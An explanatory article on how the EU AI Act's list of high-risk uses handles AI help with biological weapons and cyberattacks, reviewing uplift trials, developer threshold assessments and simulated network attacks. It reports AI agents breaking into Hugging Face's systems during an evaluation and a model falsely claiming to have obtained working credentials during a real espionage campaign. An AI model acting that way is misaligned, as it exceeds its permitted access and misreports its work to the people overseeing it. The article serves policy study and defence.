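# AI help with weapons and cyberattacks under laws that list high-risk uses

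## What is a use-based AI rule, and what are weapons uplift and offensive cyber capability?

Many legislators decide which artificial intelligence (AI) a law will cover by listing consequential uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring borrowers or assisting the police. A general-purpose assistant, which answers questions on almost any subject, appears on no such list, yet it may help someone trying to make a weapon or break into a computer network. Some laws therefore add a second kind of duty, which depends on what an AI model can do. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, contains both use-based and capability-based duties.

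### Two people ask the same question

Suppose two people ask an AI assistant the same question about how a pathogen passes from one host to the next. One is a doctoral student writing a literature review, and the other hopes to start an outbreak. Two other people paste in the same server code and ask whether it contains a flaw that an outsider could exploit. One maintains the software and wants to repair it, while the other wants to attack a hospital that runs it.

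The assistant receives the same words from each person, so it has no reason to answer them differently unless it knows more about them. Whether an exchange is harmless or dangerous depends on what the person wants and does next, which lies outside the conversation. Specialists call such knowledge and tools dual-use because they can be used for both legitimate and harmful purposes.

Police can use criminal law against a would-be attacker if they find him in time. An AI law applies earlier, to the companies that build and supply the assistant, and it must specify what fact about their product triggers a duty.

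### A listed use or a capability

A use-based rule applies to an AI system because of its purpose. If the law lists recruitment as a high-risk use, its duties apply to software sold for screening job applicants. A capability-based rule applies because of what a model can do, whatever anyone uses it for. A legal commentary on Mondaq, a website that carries articles by law firms, compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft and a very capable general-purpose model to a jet engine, which a buyer could fit to civilian or military craft. Like the engine, the model may be dangerous before anyone knows how it will be used.

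The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, started from the uses of AI because harm seemed to depend on context. The same face-matching software can unlock its owner's phone or help police surveil a crowd, and a rule for the software itself would burden the first use in order to control the second. The *Explanatory Memorandum* to the Commission's 2021 proposal promised intervention "tailored to those concrete situations where there is a justified cause for concern", and only very limited transparency duties for everything below the high-risk class. The EU's heads of government had also called in October 2020 for a clear determination of which AI applications should count as high-risk, which amounted to a political instruction to draw up something like a list.

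The Commission modelled its draft AI rules on EU product-safety law. Under that law, a manufacturer states what a toy or medical device is for, checks it against the requirements for such products (in some cases with an independent testing body), attaches the CE mark to declare that it meets them, and only then sells it. The Commission designed the AI requirements to fit into these existing checks, so that the maker of a medical device containing AI could satisfy both sets of rules in one procedure. Much of the draft's wording came from a 2008 EU decision on product rules.

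A procedure of this kind needs a purpose to test against, which the Act calls the "intended purpose". The European Commission's online text of *Article 3*, which contains the Act's definitions, defines this as the use that the provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The same article defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside that purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour. Both definitions suit a surgical robot better than an assistant marketed as having no particular purpose.

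The difficulty with capability is measuring it. Nobody can test a model before it exists, and later tests are expensive and open to dispute. Laws therefore often use training compute as a stand-in, meaning the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. By a common rule of thumb, this is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) multiplied by the number of tokens (words and fragments of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text would need roughly 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This measure is useful because a developer can calculate it in advance. But it only measures the computation used in training, and two models with equal training compute may differ a good deal in what they can do.

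### How the EU AI Act is built

The Act applies different rules to systems and to models. Article 3, in the Commission's text, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The article doesn't define an AI model, but in ordinary usage the model is the trained component and the system is the product that a company builds around it. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can integrate into many products. The assistant that the two askers opened is a system built on a general-purpose model.

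The provider is whoever develops a system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name, free of charge or not. The deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority, except in "a personal non-professional activity". A university that gives its staff the assistant is a deployer, but the second asker, typing at home outside any job, ordinarily is not. A lawyer might dispute whether preparing a crime counts as a personal activity. If the Act places a duty on anyone for what the second asker learns, it most likely falls on the provider.

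The prohibited practices are at the top of the structure. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine, including social scoring, harmful manipulation and the untargeted scraping of facial images. The ninth is new and bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. It covers systems built for that purpose, as well as systems for which such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result if the provider has not taken reasonable safety measures against it. The ban still names particular outputs, which do not include help with weapons or intrusions.

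The tier below the prohibitions covers high-risk AI systems, which companies may sell if the systems meet requirements such as those on data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. A system can count as high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, toy or lift, or a safety component of one. It can also count because its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, credit and policing. A lighter tier consists of transparency duties. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, mark synthetic content so that machines can detect it, and disclose deepfakes. The Act places few or no requirements on other systems.

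The EU's AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. The 2021 proposal didn't include it; the Council of the EU, where national governments sit, and the European Parliament added it during negotiations. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date, explains that the Act regulates systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. All providers of such models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. They must also keep technical documentation, except for free and open-source models outside the most capable class. Providers of models in that class must also assess and reduce "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models.

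The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III by sixteen months and the duties for AI in regulated products by a year. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III duties were due to begin. The legislators justified the delay by saying that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the two European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed, whether or not the remaining standards are ready.

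| Part of the Act | What brings a system or model within it | Dates after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | A practice on the list of nine | 2 February 2025; the ninth from 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | The model's generality, with further duties for the most capable | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency | Contact with people, or synthetic content | 2 August 2026; marking duty for older generative systems from 2 December 2026 |
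| High-risk systems, Annex III | An intended purpose on the list | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems, products | A role in the safety of a regulated product, or being such a product | 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same sequence. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, adds that providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for general-purpose models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025. The Commission can already fine providers over newer models, and Mondaq's commentary puts the maximum at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover. The rules for general-purpose models, a late addition to the Act, have thus become enforceable well before the high-risk list that the Commission first designed the Act around.

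### Weapons, intrusions and the meaning of uplift

The dangers at issue involve either chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons or offensive cyber capability, which is a model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems or to carry out an intrusion. The Act mentions offensive cyber capability among the factors relevant to systemic risk.

A model can gain either ability without its developer intending it. Mondaq's commentary gives the example of Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, whose skill at finding software vulnerabilities appears to come from its general skill with code. A model that can understand and modify complex software can also find its flaws. This skill would be useful to both the maintainer and the intruder in the opening example. Anthropic restricted access to vetted partners, partly to give defenders time to adapt.

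The danger such a model adds depends on what people could do without it. Uplift is how much AI raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the other tools that person already has. If *p*₀ is the chance of success with search engines, textbooks and other available tools, and *p*₁ is the chance when the person also has the AI, then the uplift is *p*₁ − *p*₀ or, as a ratio, *p*₁/*p*₀.

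A claim that a model "provides uplift" means little unless the person making it states who the users are and what they had before. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 novices succeed at a task with ordinary tools, and 50 of 1,000 succeed when they also have an assistant. The uplift is three percentage points, or a factor of 2.5. If the comparison is instead with novices who had no tools at all, of whom only one in 1,000 succeeds, the factor is 50, though the assistant is the same. If 600 of 1,000 specialists would succeed without the assistant and 630 succeed with it, the gain is again three points, but the factor is only 1.05.

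Harmful projects also tend to have several stages, all of which must succeed. With four independent stages and an even chance at each, the whole project has a one-in-sixteen chance of success (0.5⁴ = 6.25%). An assistant that made one stage certain would double that chance to 12.5%. But if the person cannot complete another stage, perhaps because he cannot obtain the materials, the overall chance stays at zero however good the answers are. So a model's high score on a biology exam does not by itself establish uplift, while a modest improvement at the one stage where most people fail could matter a great deal. For the student and the would-be attacker, an answer to the question about the pathogen may be almost no help if any library holds it, but the assistant may help much more if it goes on to correct their mistakes.

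### Decisions about people and skills given to people

The lists of high-risk uses mostly concern decisions that AI systems make, or help to make, about people. The Commission's overview page justifies AI rules by noting that people often cannot find out why a system reached a decision, such as one about hiring or an application for a public benefit. The Omnibus's recitals name the faults that the high-risk requirements address, including bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy and a lack of transparency. The second asker can get his answer without any of these faults. The assistant gives him a correct and clear reply without deciding anything about him or anyone else, and greater accuracy would only make the reply more useful to him. The people in danger are strangers who have never used the product and do not know about the conversation. They are in danger because the system has given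 someone knowledge and skill, which a list of decisions about people does not cover, although one successful attack could do far more damage than a wrongly refused loan.

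## How much do current models help with weapons and cyberattacks?

The best public evidence on biological weapons comes from one laboratory trial, in which mid-2025 AI models gave novices no significant advantage. Developers believe their 2026 models help more, but they have tested this mostly with exams and written plans. Cyberattacks are easier to study, because testers can let a model attack a simulated network and count how often it takes control. In May 2026, the UK government's testers reported that one model had taken control in six of ten attempts.

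### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested uplift directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and randomly split them into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI, then worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

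Together, the five tasks modelled the production of a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a type of virus that does not cause disease. Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance, as the number of people who completed the three central tasks.

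Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3%, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Its members also succeeded at that task about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored across the tasks. But the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI came to rate its help lower, while the people without it grew more convinced it would have helped them.

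### What the null result rules out

A null result means the researchers did not detect a difference, but one may still exist. Only nine people completed the central tasks, so luck could easily have hidden a real effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Since 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, this corresponds to a success rate of about 1.6% to 17% with AI. The result is therefore compatible with AI seriously hindering novices or more than doubling their chances of success.

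Hong and colleagues had expected much higher success rates when they chose the size of the trial, at 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they actually observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A standard approximation shows how large a trial would need to be. With *p*₀ and *p*₁ again as the success rates without and with AI, each group needs roughly

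*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

people, where the constants correspond to a one-sided 5% significance test and a 90% chance of detecting the effect. The rates that the researchers expected give about 72 per group, close to the 75 they aimed for. If AI doubles a rate of 6.6%, the formula gives about 350 per group, or 700 people in a laboratory for eight weeks.

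Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical analysis that they had not planned in advance. They estimate that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 (the upper end matches the earlier interval by coincidence). The analysis gives a probability of about 86% that AI helps at all. Multiplying 1.4 by itself for each task in a sequence would overstate the effect, since the same analysis gives a factor of only 1.32 for completing the three central tasks together.

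These numbers are strong evidence against the claim that a mid-2025 model could turn most novices into competent virologists over a summer. They are only weak evidence against a moderate benefit, and 40% more successes would matter a good deal if each success could start an outbreak. The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, since participants did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and they practised the steps separately without joining them into one project. But they had only half-days to work in and could not study at home, and 40% of those with AI never showed it a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. One of their funders, an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

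### Can written advice replace hands-on skill?

Before the trial, researchers disagreed about how much good advice helps someone who lacks practical skill. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the published research and concluded that current language models posed no immediate biological risk. It listed four experiments in which people used a model to plan a biological attack. In the earliest, small groups of students without scientific training got worrying answers, but the experiment had no comparison group using only the internet. RAND, an American research organisation, included such a group in a study of 45 people and found that plans made with AI did not score significantly higher. OpenAI found no statistically significant uplift among 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model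 but did not say how many people took part.

Peppin and colleagues' main argument, which does not depend on these small studies, is that information helps mainly at the beginning of an attempt to cause an outbreak. The attacker still has to obtain materials, make the organism, test it and release it. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. They therefore want evaluators to study the whole chain of steps, and would focus on AI built for biology before general-purpose models. Several of them worked for Cohere or Mistral AI, which sell language models, while others worked at universities and independent institutes.

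Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, take the opposite view. They argue that safety assessments give too much weight to tacit knowledge, which is skill gained through practice that is hard to put into words. Their main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who synthesised explosives in 2011 without formal expertise. They also asked three models from 2024 how to recover live poliovirus from synthetic DNA and judged the guidance accurate. They argue that existing tests overlook how AI can help people who are already skilled. They want better tests but concede that it may be too late for these to make much difference.

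Brent and McKelvey checked what the models wrote. Hong and colleagues tested what novices could do with such advice, and nearly all of them fell short, which favours Peppin and colleagues. But the trial also partly supports Brent and McKelvey. More than half of the people with only the internet learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be harder because people usually learn it from a mentor. Nine people with almost no experience also completed all three central tasks, though they were given a laboratory and materials. The danger may come less from the average novice than from a rare person who is unusually able and persistent, and a trial of 153 volunteers provides little information about such people.

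### What developers report about 2026 models

Developers have since released more capable models, and most of the evidence about these comes from the developers themselves. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, called CB-1 and CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the document in which the company reports its tests of the two models, gives the definitions:

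- **CB-1** concerns weapons of known types. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.
- **CB-2** concerns new weapons. A model reaches it if it can replace the scarce experts whose skill is now the main barrier to developing them, so that a well-funded team no longer has to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists.

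In June 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, although it found this hard to say with full confidence. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2 but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also believed Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Fable 5, the public version, is the same trained model with additional safeguards.

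The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from an exercise with a peaceful aim. Six biologists with doctorates were each paired with an expert in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were more general biologists. Independent graders rated two of the generalist pairs above all three specialist pairs, and estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. The model may have made up for missing specialist knowledge. But there were only six pairs, and none worked without the model, so the time saved is only the graders' estimate.

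Anthropic also asked five teams of three people to plan a catastrophic biological attack on paper. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. In a separate trial on chemical weapons, seven chemists worked with the model and three with only the internet. Anthropic found that the model helped significantly, although a comparison group of three is too small for a precise estimate. On a virology exam that includes images, Mythos 5 scored 0.56, against an expert average of 0.221. Hong and colleagues chose the models in their trial partly for their high scores on this exam, but those scores did not translate into success in the lab.

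Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, mainly because the model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new and tended to carry out flawed plans even after detecting the flaws. Anthropic could not test in a laboratory whether any of the biological designs would work. It concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from new weapons was low but higher than for any of its previous models.

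People with more expertise benefited more from the model in these exercises, which supports Brent and McKelvey's point about skilled users. It also suggests that Hong and colleagues, who recruited only novices, may have studied the people who stand to gain least. Their trial is relevant to the question behind CB-1 but offers almost no evidence on CB-2, which concerns well-funded teams of trained scientists.

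Anthropic's later assessments have followed the same pattern. In July 2026 it treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and in September it again decided that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, had not crossed CB-2. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* noted that this decision depended heavily on exercises with human participants. The latest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of was from May.

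Exercises with people take time and money, and few companies publish them. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, compared seven developers in *Human uplift trials* (2025) and listed one trial by Anthropic and none by the other six. OpenAI's study of 100 people dates from 2024 and used the older GPT-4. By early October 2026 nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, so nobody outside the companies can say with confidence whether the factor of about 1.4 has grown.

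### Attacks on a simulated network

Testers can watch a model attempt an entire cyberattack. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK government's AI Security Institute used a simulated corporate network named "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

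The institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview soon afterwards and published the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May. The newer version finished in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in three of ten. With so few attempts, the newer version would beat the older one by this much about one time in five by chance, even if the two were equally capable. But the newer version also completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. So the revision probably did improve a model that the institute had already tested.

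The institute also tracks the length of tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026 it had lowered its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The true rate is hard to determine, partly because only six of the test tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though the institute limited how much text the models could generate.

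Most large companies would be harder to attack than the simulated networks, where the model started with access, no defenders responded, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small and weakly defended company networks without human help once it was inside. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

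### Hardened targets and a real campaign

OpenAI has since claimed that one of its models can defeat stronger defences. The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's internal policy on dangerous capabilities, includes a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if, without human intervention, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them. It also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

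OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August 2026, said the company could not rule out this level for Astra, a model then in development. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, named Astra as OpenAI's first model to reach it. OpenAI repeated this in its *Safety overview* (2026) on 3 September, when it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with tighter limits on who could use its most advanced cyber capabilities.

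Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark that tests whether models can develop attacks from known flaws. It might have learned about some of these flaws in training, so OpenAI prepared a new test with 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and while taking it discovered and used two flaws that were not publicly known. Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it produced working attacks on both. OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and judged the result itself, but outsiders can check part of the evidence because OpenAI is reporting the two new flaws to the people who maintain the software. In September, Anthropic made the less specific claim that Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 had the strongest cyber capabilities of any models it had released.

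Attackers were already using weaker models against real targets. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to try to spy on about thirty organisations. The group broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions in each operation. The model also made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained login details that did not work.

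These figures come only from Anthropic, which published few technical details that others could check. The case also had no comparison group. A state-sponsored group presumably had skilled hackers before it used Claude, so it probably had a high chance of breaking into some of the thirty organisations without AI. The campaign is better evidence that AI saves attackers labour than that it lets them do something new. Saving labour can still increase total harm, because the same number of people can attack more targets.

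### What a law can wait for

The evidence is better for cyberattacks than for weapons because researchers can safely test more of a cyberattack. A simulated network runs the same kinds of software as a real one, and a tester can reset it and try again. If a model identifies an apparent flaw, the tester can run the attack to see whether it works. These tests carry some risk. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. But with proper isolation, researchers can observe almost the entire attack.

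Nobody can run the same kind of test with a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that such testing is often illegal because it is dangerous, and that governments and companies keep important evidence confidential to prevent misuse. Researchers therefore have to study a harmless virus, a written plan or an exam, each of which leaves out part of the real task. Hong and colleagues observed real laboratory work but not how people would acquire materials, while Anthropic's teams planned an entire attack without making anything. Combining the results would not show how often a person who passed one stage would also pass the next.

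A law that applied only after proof of harm would therefore work differently for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Legislators could ask for a demonstration that a model can take over a realistic network, and a testing institute could provide it before anyone suffered a loss. For a biological weapon, the only complete proof would be an attack. Partial proof also arrives late, since Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, and four months later Anthropic was assessing a much stronger model.

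Anthropic and OpenAI have taken precautions without proof that their models have reached dangerous capability levels. Anthropic applies its CB-1 protections although it is unsure whether its models have crossed the threshold. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release after deciding only that it could not rule out the Critical level. A law could make this approach compulsory by requiring safeguards unless the developer can show that its model lacks the capability. This would also hinder some legitimate users, and OpenAI acknowledges that its own safeguards sometimes slow or stop defensive security work. Peppin and colleagues also warn against making assessments mandatory when the methods behind them are weak. The warning applies more to biology than to cybersecurity, where the tests already measure something close to the harm itself. Legislators who want to cover both dangers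 will have to act on weaker evidence for weapons than for cyberattacks, or require developers to pay for larger laboratory trials that could improve the evidence on weapons.

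## Why does an assistant that answers biology or hacking questions fit no listed high-risk use?

A general-purpose assistant does not become a high-risk AI system under the EU AI Act by helping someone with a weapon or an intrusion, even if it does well on a virology exam or in attacks on a simulated network. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include weapons or hacking, and a system's status depends on the use its provider intends, which is rarely an attack. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make it harder for a provider to deny that it intends a listed use, but would not add weapons or hacking to the list.

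### The product route

A system can be high-risk because of its role in a regulated product. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the two conditions in Article 6(1) that a system must meet. First, the provider must intend it as a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws in Annex I, or the system must itself be such a product. Second, those laws must require an independent body to assess the product before sale.

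An assistant that people open in a browser is none of these things. If a company built the same model into a surgical robot, the robot's software might be high-risk, but only because it could harm the patient. The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property. An assistant that correctly answers a question about how a pathogen spreads has not failed or malfunctioned.

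The Digital Omnibus slightly narrowed this route to high-risk status in 2026. AI that serves only convenience or non-safety user assistance is no longer a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, a chat function that tells visitors which floor they need would not make a lift's software high-risk.

### The eight areas of Annex III

The other route to high-risk status is Annex III, which lists particular uses under each of its eight areas. The European Commission describes this list as exhaustive, so a use that only resembles a listed one doesn't count. Springlex's web edition, *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* (2024), gives the full wording beside the Act's explanatory recitals. In most areas, a listed use can be closely related to an attack without covering help with one.

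| Area | Listed uses, in brief | Closest example to weapons or hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance, sorting them by sensitive traits, recognising emotions | Picking out a suspect on camera |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity | Monitoring a water supply for faults |
| Education | Admission, grading, choosing a level of education, monitoring exams | Grading a virology exam |
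| Employment | Recruitment, promotion, dismissal, allocating tasks, monitoring staff | Screening applicants for a laboratory job |
| Essential services | Public benefits, credit, life and health insurance, emergency calls | Dispatching ambulances after an attack |
| Law enforcement | Assessing victims, suspects and evidence, polygraphs, profiling | Assessing whether a suspect will offend |
| Migration and borders | Polygraphs, risk assessment, visa and asylum applications, identification | Assessing the security risk a traveller poses |
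| Justice and democracy | Helping judges apply the law, influencing votes | Researching the law for a hacker's trial |

An assistant that helps a would-be attacker prepare fits none of the listed high-risk uses. He could encounter high-risk systems when he applies for a laboratory job, crosses a border or comes under police investigation, but those systems help an institution to judge him.

The entry on critical infrastructure looks closest to hacking, since attackers target power grids and water supplies. It covers AI "intended to be used as safety components" in running such services. Under Recital 55, these components directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity or people's health and safety, but the infrastructure can function without them. Its examples are systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. The drafters considered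 large-scale danger to life, but expected it to come from the failure of a component.

A water company might use one program to monitor the pressure in its pipes and another to watch its computer network for intruders. The pressure monitor may be high-risk, but the intruder detector is not, because the same recital excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity. A general assistant that an outsider uses to look for a way into the network fits the entry even less, because it is not part of the water system.

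The law-enforcement entry lists five uses, all by enforcement authorities, others acting on their behalf, or EU bodies supporting them. Recital 59 explains that these uses are listed because the police hold far more power than the people they investigate, and a flawed system could lead to someone's wrongful surveillance or arrest. An assistant may therefore be high-risk when detectives use it to assess whether a suspect is likely to build a bomb, but not when the suspect uses it.

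The Commission reads "on behalf of" to include private firms that an authority outsources its work to. A developer that decides on its own to scan its users' conversations for signs of an attack probably remains outside the entry, even though it is looking for the same people as the police.

One entry does concern the effect of a system's output on the public. It covers AI intended to influence an election, a referendum or the way people vote, if voters are directly exposed to the output. Legislators listed this use because of what it could do to a society, even though no institution is deciding about an individual. They did not list help with weapons, though they could have described it in a similar way.

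Article 6(3) lets a provider show that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task. But nothing in Article 6 lets an authority classify an unlisted system as high-risk by showing that it is dangerous. Only an amendment could add such a system, and the Commission's power to amend the list is limited.

### The bans and the disclosure duty

Outside the high-risk tier, the Act's rules for AI systems are mainly the prohibitions in Article 5 and the transparency duties in Article 50. The most relevant prohibition is the ban on manipulation, which covers systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort someone's judgement and lead to a decision likely to cause significant harm to that person or others. The ban might apply to an assistant that talked a user into an attack, but truthfully answering a user who already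 has a plan is not manipulation.

Another ban covers using AI to predict someone's crimes solely from profiling or personality traits. It restricts how the authorities may look for attackers and doesn't address AI that helps attackers.

The newest ban, on nonconsensual sexual images of real people and on child sexual abuse material, is more instructive because it can apply to a system that nobody built to produce such material. The provider of such a system needs reasonable safeguards that account for reasonably foreseeable misuse. *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss, concludes that the ban therefore covers providers of general-purpose generative AI as well as makers of "nudifier" apps. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence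 pushback* (2026).

The Commission had not proposed this ban. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, an account by another law firm, Cuatrecasas, traces it to the negotiating position that the Council adopted in March 2026. The European Parliament put forward an equivalent, and the final text was law by July. EU legislators can therefore attach a duty to the foreseeable misuse of a general-purpose tool within months, once they agree on an output that nobody should be able to obtain. They have not done this for weapons or intrusions, where it would also be harder to say which answers to forbid.

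Article 50 instead requires disclosure of AI and machine-readable marks on synthetic content, which the Commission hopes will reduce impersonation, deception and fraud. But Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) points out that the people most responsible for fraud are the least likely to label anything, so disclosure duties mostly affect those who intend to comply.

Someone who asks an assistant about a pathogen knows they are talking to a machine, so a notice saying so changes nothing. Machine-readable marks might help against intrusions that begin with a deceptive email, because a mail filter could look for them. But the attacker could reword the text to remove the marks, and they wouldn't help when an assistant finds a flaw in a server.

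### Why intended purpose decides the matter

A system is high-risk under Annex III only if its intended purpose includes a listed use. The European Commission calls intended purpose the "only relevant determinant", so foreseeable misuse is not enough, although it can be enough to bring a system under the ban on sexual images. The provider has to assess the system before putting it on the market, and so before any user has typed a question. Having a human check the output does not change this assessment, although human involvement may help the provider claim one of the exemptions in Article 6(3).

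The definitions in Article 3 then exclude misuse as a matter of logic, since points 12 and 13 place reasonably foreseeable misuse outside the intended purpose. Let *L* be the set of uses listed in Annex III, *P* the uses within a system's intended purpose, and *M* its foreseeable misuses. Leaving aside the exemptions, a system is high-risk under Annex III if

*P* ∩ *L* ≠ ∅,

that is, if at least one intended use is on the list. By definition, *P* ∩ *M* = ∅.

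For almost any commercial assistant, help with weapons is a misuse rather than an intended purpose, and it is not on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Either fact would be enough to keep such help from making the assistant high-risk. If legislators added weapons to the list, a provider that had clearly ruled out such help could still say that it was misuse. If a provider openly included weapons design in its assistant's intended purpose, the list would still have no matching entry. Such a provider would probably be selling to armed forces, and Article 2(3) excludes systems made or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes from the Act.

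Beginning with the provider's purpose makes sense because it lets a company find out its legal duties before the first sale. If any foreseeable misuse made a tool high-risk, almost every general tool would qualify. The weakness is that the provider writes the description on which its own duties depend.

Article 25 of the Act deals with part of this problem. If a customer changes the purpose of an assistant that is not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk, for example by turning it into a tool for shortlisting job applicants, the customer takes on the provider's duties. Someone who uses the assistant to design weapons also gives it a new purpose in the ordinary sense, but weapons design is not on the list of high-risk uses.

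### A general-purpose assistant that excludes nothing

A provider might try to avoid the list by describing its assistant as suitable for anything. Under paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines, the European Commission would treat a system's intended purpose as including high-risk uses if its documents present it as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses. This applies particularly where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. The relevant documents include instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policies, advertising and technical documentation.

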